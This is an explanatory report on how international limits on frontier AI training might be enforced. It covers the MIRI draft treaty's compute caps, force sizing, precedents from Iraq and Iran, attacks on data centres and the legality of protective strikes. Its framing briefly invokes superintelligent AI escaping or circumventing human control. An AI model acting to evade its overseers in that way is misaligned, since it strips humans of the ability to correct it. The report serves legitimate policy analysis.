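# Enforcing International Limits on AI Development: Shared Forces, Their Command and the Soldiers Who Would Serve

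## Limits on AI development and the question of who enforces them

International limits on AI development are proposed treaty rules that would cap, monitor or halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No such treaty is in force. Supporters of such a treaty mostly fear artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task and might escape human control. Other supporters worry more about cyberattacks, new biological weapons or an arms race between states.

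A limits agreement needs prohibitions, a way to check that states respect them, and someone to act when a state or company breaks them. Drafters have written at length about prohibitions and checking, but far less about who would have to enter a data centre against its owner's will and whose orders those people would follow. No enforcement force exists today. The term here means armed personnel who act for an international body to uphold a limits agreement.

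### Chips as the point of control

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the program performs well on a large body of data. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. The largest runs now take more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Runs on that scale need thousands of specialised chips working in parallel over fast links, in buildings with enough power and cooling for them. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

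This dependence on hardware makes limits checkable. A large data centre is harder to hide than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick, because it shows up in satellite images and on the electricity grid. Few companies are involved in making the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted a treaty and published a short guide to it, the *Summary*. According to the *Summary*, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and ASML is the only supplier of TSMC's machines. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count new chips as they leave.

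Chips already in use are harder to account for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of the MIRI draft, judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000. For anything smaller they rely on the host country's authorities, who can order owners to report their chips, check sales records and question technicians. Yet at the H100's full rated speed, 10,000 chips can perform 10^24 operations, the draft's ceiling for a single training run, in a little over a day, and 1,000 chips can do so in under two weeks. If a government hid a cluster of that size, other states would have to depend on informants, short-notice inspections and their own spies.

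Better software also weakens hardware limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and a limit on hardware alone would soon have to extend to universities and eventually homes. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training. Checking research takes different work, including interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, although the team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

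### The MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft treaty in November 2025. It is the most detailed one on the subject. Its numbers are the team's first guesses, and the team expects negotiators to revise them.

Parties would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit the training code and an estimate of the total computation in advance, and give supervised access to the data. Training could start only after inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the site, had approved it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. Many of those models are openly available, so nobody can withdraw them, but states can still stop large modifications.

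The main ceiling on training computation is low by present standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would prefer a rule based on what a system can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead and leave a margin for better algorithms.

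The hardware rule follows from these figures. Any linked set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility, meaning a data centre whose AI chips the state has declared and opened to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

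Two institutions would run the system. The Executive Council starts with the United States and China as its only members and may admit others. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections, short-notice visits that a party can request when it suspects cheating. The Council acts only by consensus, so neither founding member can act through it without the other's agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, which is under the Council, keeps the register of chips, coordinates inspections and maintains the technical rules. Its Director-General can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

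However, the technical body is weaker than a world inspectorate. Governments would still do much of the checking, and the United States and China would each run a parallel verification effort with their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues designed it this way because they expect the two countries to distrust each other and any intermediary. Enforcement would also rely on national means. Sanctions come first, and the last resort is a "protective action", the draft's term for a state's own cyber or military action to stop prohibited AI development.

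### Who would act under the published drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, with much simpler institutions. States would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP themselves. The ban was wider in one respect, since it covered possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, rehearse plans for halting a dangerous training run, and refer suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. The treaty requires each state to "take appropriate measures" to enforce it and provides no troops or police.

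*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, is related to the MIRI draft but proposes something closer to a conventional international organisation. It uses the same FLOP ceiling and 16-chip rule, but replaces the two-member council with one of 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council would hold seats, and most decisions would need only a majority. The new agency, rather than the parties, would monitor the chips. It would have a conference of all parties, the council and a technical secretariat, but no armed service.

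So none of these three treaty texts gives the international body a force of its own. In at least one case this reflects a considered view. Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) for a coalition of strong countries backed by "credible deterrence", and expressly not for a global regulator. The advantage is that strong countries already have armies. But enforcement would depend each time on whether a powerful government wanted to act, and weaker parties would have to trust the strong ones to police themselves.

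A treaty that did provide for a force could raise it in several ways. In a lent force, governments temporarily place national units at the international body's disposal. In a merged force, they permanently combine national units or crews under a common structure. In a directly recruited force, the international body itself hires, pays and commands individuals. States and international organisations have tried or planned versions of each for purposes other than AI, and that record is the best available evidence of how an enforcement force would work.

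### The dispute over whether limits are needed

Many people doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be as dangerous as MIRI believes. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the chance lower. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, wrote of "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though he also thought governments should take the possibility seriously. Other critics accept that there is some danger but object to a halt. They argue that societies have usually coped with risky technology by building defences and adapting, and that advanced AI may itself help researchers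 make AI safe. They say a halt would forgo medical and economic gains, and monitoring chips and scientists would give governments powers that they could abuse. MIRI's team concedes most of these costs but argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable and that a warning may come too late to act on. The disagreement is therefore about how likely catastrophe is and how much notice the world would get, and neither side can settle those questions by experiment.

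### Politics in late 2026

President Trump sides with the critics. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its writing, so in official American documents the phrase means AI in general. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses it this way. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

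The same caution applies to the Super Intelligence Dialogue between the United States and China. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Around 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had established it and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, on Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither Sputnik nor Rediff reported a session of the dialogue itself, and it remains unconfirmed whether it met in November as promised. Warnings and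 shared testing practices could in time support a limits agreement, but nothing in the announced agenda restricts what either country may build.

Legislators in both Britain and the United States have gone further than their governments. The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented on 8 September, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities responsible. More than 70 MPs and peers endorsed the bill, but the government told them it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

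Such a bill rarely becomes law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles. That debate probably did not happen. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a forthcoming debate led by another MP as the first of its kind.

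The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison terms of up to 20 years. The United States would also pursue international agreements, work with allies and use export controls, but the summary does not mention force. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee, and puts the trigger for the pause at 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling. He also reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which helps the sponsors somewhat. But bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, and a reintroduced version would still face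 Trump's veto.

The British government has meanwhile moved towards diplomacy. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he would seek a "Manchester compact" at the G20 summit of major economies in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants, none of which is a cap on training: human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for public benefit.

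## Setting the tasks and the size of the force

The tasks of an enforcement force determine how many people it needs and what training they should have. An agreement to limit AI development could give the force five tasks, from mildest to gravest: guarding monitored facilities, escorting inspectors, securing a site during an inspection, seizing smuggled chips, and disabling a facility whose occupants resist. Only the last task always requires soldiers.

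### From guard duty to military action

Guards at a monitored facility would check people and vehicles at the gates to stop anyone from removing chips, bringing in undeclared ones or tampering with the monitoring equipment. Police officers or civilian guards can do this work, with some help from equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has no armed guards. It relies instead on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to IAEA figures that Scher and colleagues quote. But cameras can only show a breach, and if the government itself is cheating, the local police will not respond. International guards could at least delay an intruder, and a government that overpowered them would find it hard to claim that the breach was a misunderstanding.

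Inspectors need bodyguards in some countries and soldiers in war zones. Escorts would have a modest workload, since the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory. An escort can protect inspectors from a hostile crowd but cannot get them into a site that the host country's army is blocking.

Securing a site is mostly police and customs work. Once the Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, the host government has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, officials from a party may watch the site and search any person or vehicle that leaves. Technicians would have to help, because searches at the gate don't stop a training run, and someone inside can send a finished model's weights out over a network.

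Stopping chip smuggling also takes detectives more than soldiers. One H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, and it travels in ordinary freight. Investigators find such shipments through sales records, bank transfers and informants. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a smuggling network without military help and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Navies or coastguards would be needed only if a ship at sea refused to stop.

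If a facility's operator gives in, technicians can cut the power and remove the chips. If armed people defend the building, soldiers must either take control of it before technicians can enter or destroy the equipment from a distance. Cyber sabotage needs specialists, who may work entirely remotely. The draft forbids permanent occupation, annexation and regime change, so a force that follows it only has to enter a site, disable it and leave. That force can be much smaller than an army that must hold territory.

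### How fast a violator could move

A violator with enough chips could finish a prohibited run before anyone arrived. An H100 chip spends part of its time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, 1,000 chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14), or 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which make each chip about 2.5 times faster.

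| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Time on the faster assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The draft's deadlines are short for a treaty but long compared with these figures. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining state can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the 24 hours for access begin when the Council agrees. Even if the Council agreed at once, inspectors might wait six days from the complaint. At 40% utilisation, any cluster of more than about 4,800 chips could complete the run in that time.

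A state may also skip the exchange of letters and request an inspection immediately. A violator would then need about 29,000 chips to finish within the 24 hours. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, and none of the time limits begin to run until somebody notices the violation. Scher and colleagues kept the periods short, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before taking protective action, and they concede that even five days may be too long.

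Missing the deadline would not necessarily be a disaster, because the ceiling is deliberately low. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, would take 100,000 chips 29 days and 10,000 chips more than nine months. If danger begins only at that scale, an enforcement force would have weeks to act. But nobody knows the scale at which danger begins, and better algorithms would keep lowering it.

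At the largest sites, the people who can stop a run have to be inside already, because troops from another continent would arrive after a seven-hour run had ended. These sites would normally be monitored facilities with inspectors present, and the technical body could order a pause as soon as the inspectors saw something alarming. If the operator ignored the order, someone on site would have to be able to cut the power. The draft also allows for chips that the Council could switch off remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of such controls to take two to five years to develop.

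A run on a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips takes weeks, and most of the effort goes into finding the cluster, so detectives matter more than fast transport. A hidden site with around 10,000 chips is harder to deal with because, although intelligence services could probably find it, the run would take only three days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every monitored cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If loading and flying took another 24 hours, a unit on standby would arrive halfway through the run. It could take longer to reach a secret site, which might be much more remote. A force meant to handle such cases would need units in several regions, ready to leave within hours, and the decision to send them would have to be just as quick.

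### How many people it would take

Keeping one person on duty at a guard post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, illness and training raise that to about five. Units serving abroad also need replacements. As a rule of thumb, an army keeps two units at home for each one it deploys, with one recovering and the other training.

Nobody knows how many facilities would be monitored, so the estimates below use two cases. The first is 200 sites, which assumes that governments consolidate their chips thoroughly. The second is 700 sites, close to the number of declared nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors, according to Scher and colleagues. Both cases assume four guard posts per site and 1,000 response troops worldwide, in five units of 200. These assumptions are illustrative and untested.

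The price per person is based on UN peacekeeping. The General Assembly approved about $5.6 billion for the year to June 2025, when roughly 60,000 soldiers and police officers were serving in UN missions, which comes to a little over $90,000 each. Later budgets are a poorer guide because a cash shortage led the UN to send many peacekeepers home.

| | 200 sites | 700 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Guards (sites × 4 posts × 5 people) | 4,000 | 14,000 |
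| Response troops | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total on deployment | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Total with two replacements for each | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Yearly cost of those on deployment, at $90,000 each | $450 million | $1.35 billion |

The last row leaves out the cost of the people at home, whom national governments pay in UN peacekeeping. If the international body paid for them at the same rate, the total would triple, to $1.35 billion for 200 sites and about $4 billion for 700. Response troops would also cost more than ordinary peacekeepers because they need aircraft on standby and more training. Governments that could agree on a treaty could still afford this force, since the $450 million for 200 sites would buy about 14,000 H100s at 2025 prices, fewer than many single data centres contain.

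Guards make up most of the total, and they do not have to be soldiers on tours of duty. If the body hired them as resident staff, only the response troops would need replacements at home, and the force for 200 sites would shrink from 15,000 people to 7,000. Having fewer sites would also reduce the number of people needed, and the draft lets the technical body require a state to move its chips into fewer buildings. The military part stays at about 3,000 people in either case, which is large enough to take a defended building from a company or a criminal group but far too small to fight a national army.

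### What force achieved in Iraq

The fullest test of disarmament by inspectors backed by military power took place in Iraq in the 1990s. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The inspectors were unarmed, and their leverage came from a trade embargo and American and British aircraft stationed nearby.

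In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when UN inspectors pursued lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi forces surrounded 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the papers. In July 1992 another team waited outside the Agriculture Ministry for more than two weeks and withdrew after a man tried to stab one of them. Iraq later let a different team in, which found nothing of value. A squad of bodyguards could have stopped the man with the knife, but it could not have forced open the ministry. Access depended on what Iraq's government expected the United States and its allies to do if it refused.

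UNSCOM nevertheless accomplished a great deal. By its own count, it supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its main failure was slowness. Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. Cooperation broke down in 1998, the inspectors left, and in December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Scher and colleagues cite the operation as a precedent for protective actions, but it was a discouraging one. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years afterwards, leaving foreign governments to guess what it was doing. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found none of the stockpiles that the United States and Britain had given as a reason for war.

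Israel had tried a strike without any inspection campaign in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the programme from Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route but also persuaded its leaders to start a secret weapons programme with more money and staff. Inspectors uncovered that programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

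### Iran's nuclear sites after the strikes

The attacks on Iran show the same trade-off on a larger scale. Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing started. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

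The physical damage to Iran's nuclear facilities seems to have lasted. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council the agency had seen no attempt to repair any facility hit in 2025 or in the war that began in February 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, had also written that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. But Grossi could not account for 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%. Weapons need about 90%, so most of the enrichment work on that material is already done.

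In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other site, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand access while it refused to condemn the attacks. He also said that Iran had built underground because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). His account is self-serving, and a state with something to hide would also build underground. Still, a government that expects bombing has a good reason to conceal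 its facilities, and this would apply to data centres too.

Sabotage without bombs has had similar results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but Iran later accumulated the uranium that inspectors now cannot find.

A strike on a data centre would probably gain time in the same way, because large numbers of chips are hard to replace when a treaty controls their supply. The weights of a trained model are like the missing uranium, but worse, because the operator can copy them to another country before the attack and no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. Force is therefore most useful before a dangerous training run is complete.

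### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The war with Iran also produced the first clear evidence of what happens when a military attacks commercial data centres. In early March 2026 drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes Amazon's statement that the attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted power, and that the water used to fight fires caused further damage. Drones cost much less than the equipment inside a data centre.

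Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), but the March attacks may not account for all of the delay. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a cruise-missile strike on Amazon's main site in Bahrain (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)), though a claim by one side in a war is weak evidence. A continuing war also makes companies reluctant to rebuild.

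Disabling a data centre looks easier than destroying an enrichment plant under a mountain. But ordinary businesses that used the facilities for computing, storage and databases also lost service. Scher and colleagues expect that states could usually shut down data centres without much collateral damage. This is plausible for a building full of AI chips, but much less so for one that also serves banks and government offices. In their draft, they ask states to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, mainly to make monitoring easier, but this would also limit the harm from a strike.

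### States with nuclear weapons

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed great power could answer an attack on its data centres by destroying the cities of the countries that sent the troops. Those countries' governments would know this beforehand, so none would join an invasion, however large the force, and an international body could not credibly threaten one. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a shared force could not compel obedience where a violation would matter most.

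Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. India struck targets in Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan struck back, and the fighting stopped after four days. Ukraine has repeatedly hit targets deep inside Russia. But neither campaign forced a nuclear power to give up a programme it considered vital. Pressure short of force has also failed against a much weaker state. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite UN sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

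A government that believed a rival was about to create superintelligence might attack if it feared extinction more than nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical team, examines a milder version called "Threat of Sabotage", in which each great power holds back its AI development because it expects rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The arrangement needs little formal cooperation, but states must be able to see one another's projects and damage them. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting a rival state get in. The team doubts this balance would be stable and rates the risk of war as high. National intelligence services and militaries would do the sabotage, so a shared force would add little.

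Other forms of pressure avoid a fight. A great power can let foreign inspectors and guards work on its territory, and can send its own police against a company that breaks the rules. If the government itself cheats, inspectors and whistleblowers can expose it, and other states can cut off its supply of chips and chip-making machines or threaten to resume development too. That threat is dangerous because carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

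States could also agree on controls before any dispute arises. Scher and colleagues mention three that their draft leaves out: switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and important data centres placed in third countries that could confiscate them. All three depend on a great power giving up some control while it still wants the agreement. Licences would also work slowly against a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. But none of the three controls requires soldiers to enter a nuclear-armed state against its will.

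## Deciding who may order the use of force

International law forbids most of what an enforcement force would do abroad. Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, states may not threaten or use force against one another, and sending troops into a data centre against the host government's wishes is clearly a use of force. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, list the exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises the action, or a state defends itself against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Whoever orders an enforcement force to act needs one of these grounds.

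### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council has the widest legal power. It must find a threat to the peace before it can impose sanctions or, if it considers sanctions inadequate, authorise military action under Article 42. The Council decides for itself what threatens the peace, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It could therefore authorise force against a prohibited training run without evidence that the developer planned to attack anyone.

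A UN Security Council decision to authorise force takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it, even when that member is the accused. The Council has no troops of its own because the talks on supplying them under Article 43 of the UN Charter failed, so in practice it authorises willing governments to act.

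The Security Council can also be slow. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council authorised force on 29 November, 17 weeks later. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks. The Council could save time by authorising force in advance, on condition that inspectors confirm a violation, but Russia and China would probably resist. In 2011 they abstained on a resolution that let states protect civilians in Libya, and they later protested that NATO had used it to help overthrow the Libyan government.

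### Consent given in advance

A government can also agree by treaty, before any dispute, that others may intervene on its territory. Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The heads of state decide, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. Lawyers disagree about whether the union would still need the Security Council's approval, which the UN Charter requires for enforcement by regional bodies.

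The union has never used this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops to protect civilians in Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused them. Burundi's president replied that his people would fight the troops as invaders, and the following month the heads of state decided not to send them. Despite Burundi's earlier signature, its government would not admit the soldiers, and the other governments did not want a war.

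Cyprus shows the opposite danger. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act to restore the island's constitutional order, each on its own if they could not agree on a joint response. Greece's military government backed a coup there in July 1974, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. The treaty allowed action only to restore that order, yet Turkish troops are still in northern Cyprus.

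### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft leaves the decision to individual governments. Under Article XII, any party may take a protective action if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target may be a party, a state outside the agreement or a private group. The action must be necessary and proportionate, but the acting state does not need a vote of the Executive Council.

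The condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The training of DeepSeek-V3, a model the public has used since 2024, exceeded the ceiling, so a company that secretly repeated it would meet the condition. Only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would then protect the company from an air strike.

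Under the draft, governments should first try trade restrictions or other sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but these steps are waived in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A large cluster can finish a prohibited run in hours or days, so the exception would cover most of the serious cases. The earlier steps would matter mainly against slow projects, such as a secret chip factory.

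The acting state must publish a statement when it begins, or as soon as security permits, that explains the protective purpose, identifies the targets and commits the state to stop under stated conditions. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ceased, there is proof that the owner has surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed. The draft does not specify who issues the certificate. If the technical body does, the United States or China could prolong its own operation by vetoing the certificate, since each can veto that body's decisions.

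Other parties promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or respond with reprisals or sanctions. This is meant to keep a limited raid from becoming a war. The promise also binds the target if it is a party, but a government that denies the violation is unlikely to keep that promise after foreign aircraft have bombed its territory.

The Executive Council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions against the offender. But the Council needs consensus, and no rule excludes a member from judging its own case, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the council decides most matters by majority, so it would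 have a better chance of ruling against a great power. It must also report its review to the conference of all parties.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave the threat of force unspoken, but they spell it out in theirs to strengthen deterrence and limit misuse. Even without a treaty, strong states can deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Article XII adds rules on evidence, publicity and review.

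### Whether self-defence covers prevention

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Article XII nonetheless relies on the claim that this right allows pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone and might arrive quickly.

Many lawyers nevertheless accept a narrow right to strike first, which they trace to the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

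The last hours of a dangerous training run might well leave no time for deliberation, as the *Caroline* standard requires, but the standard also assumes that somebody is about to attack. A company that hopes to sell a useful product and loses control of it has not attacked anyone. A government that wants superintelligence as a weapon comes closer to meeting the standard, though building a weapon is different from using it. Corn and Jensen, writing about AI in general, think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. A judge who expected superintelligence to cause human extinction might interpret the standard more broadly, but would have little precedent for doing so.

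Governments have rejected a similar claim before. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that states may act against an imminent attack but concluded that they should take more distant dangers to the Security Council. On this evidence, Article 51 would not cover most of the protective actions the MIRI draft permits.

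Some cyber operations may not need to be justified as self-defence. The Lieber Institute article argues that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably fall below the threshold of force. It might still be unlawful intervention if it coerced a state over matters the state is entitled to decide for itself. It is unclear whether even Stuxnet crossed the threshold of force. Many lawyers say it did, but no government has formally called it a use of force.

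A state with a lawful reason to use force must still obey the law of armed conflict, which governs how it fights. Just Security's analysis of Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres treats whether a state may use force and how it may fight as separate questions. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes those attacks as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres, so there is little practice to draw on. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Article XII's duty to minimise harm "wherever practical" would not replace that rule.

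### States outside the agreement

Against a state that has joined the agreement, consent may be a better legal basis for Article XII than self-defence, because the state has accepted in writing that others may act against prohibited AI development on its territory. Consent can't justify force against a state that has not joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that international law limits a state's armaments only as far as that state has accepted. An outsider that trained a model above 10^24 FLOP would therefore break no rule that binds it. If a party to the agreement attacked it, the outsider could lawfully defend itself and call on its allies.

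Withdrawal raises the same problem. Under the draft, a party may leave with 12 months' notice, during which it must remove or disable its large clusters, but it could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, and they did not authorise force.

The precedent is therefore a better argument for going through the Council. In 2004 the Council required all states, whichever treaties they had signed, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could extend the limits on AI to every UN member.

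### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments argued over whether an agreement on a dangerous technology could work if the strongest states could veto their own punishment. In January the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had the bomb. On 14 June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan.

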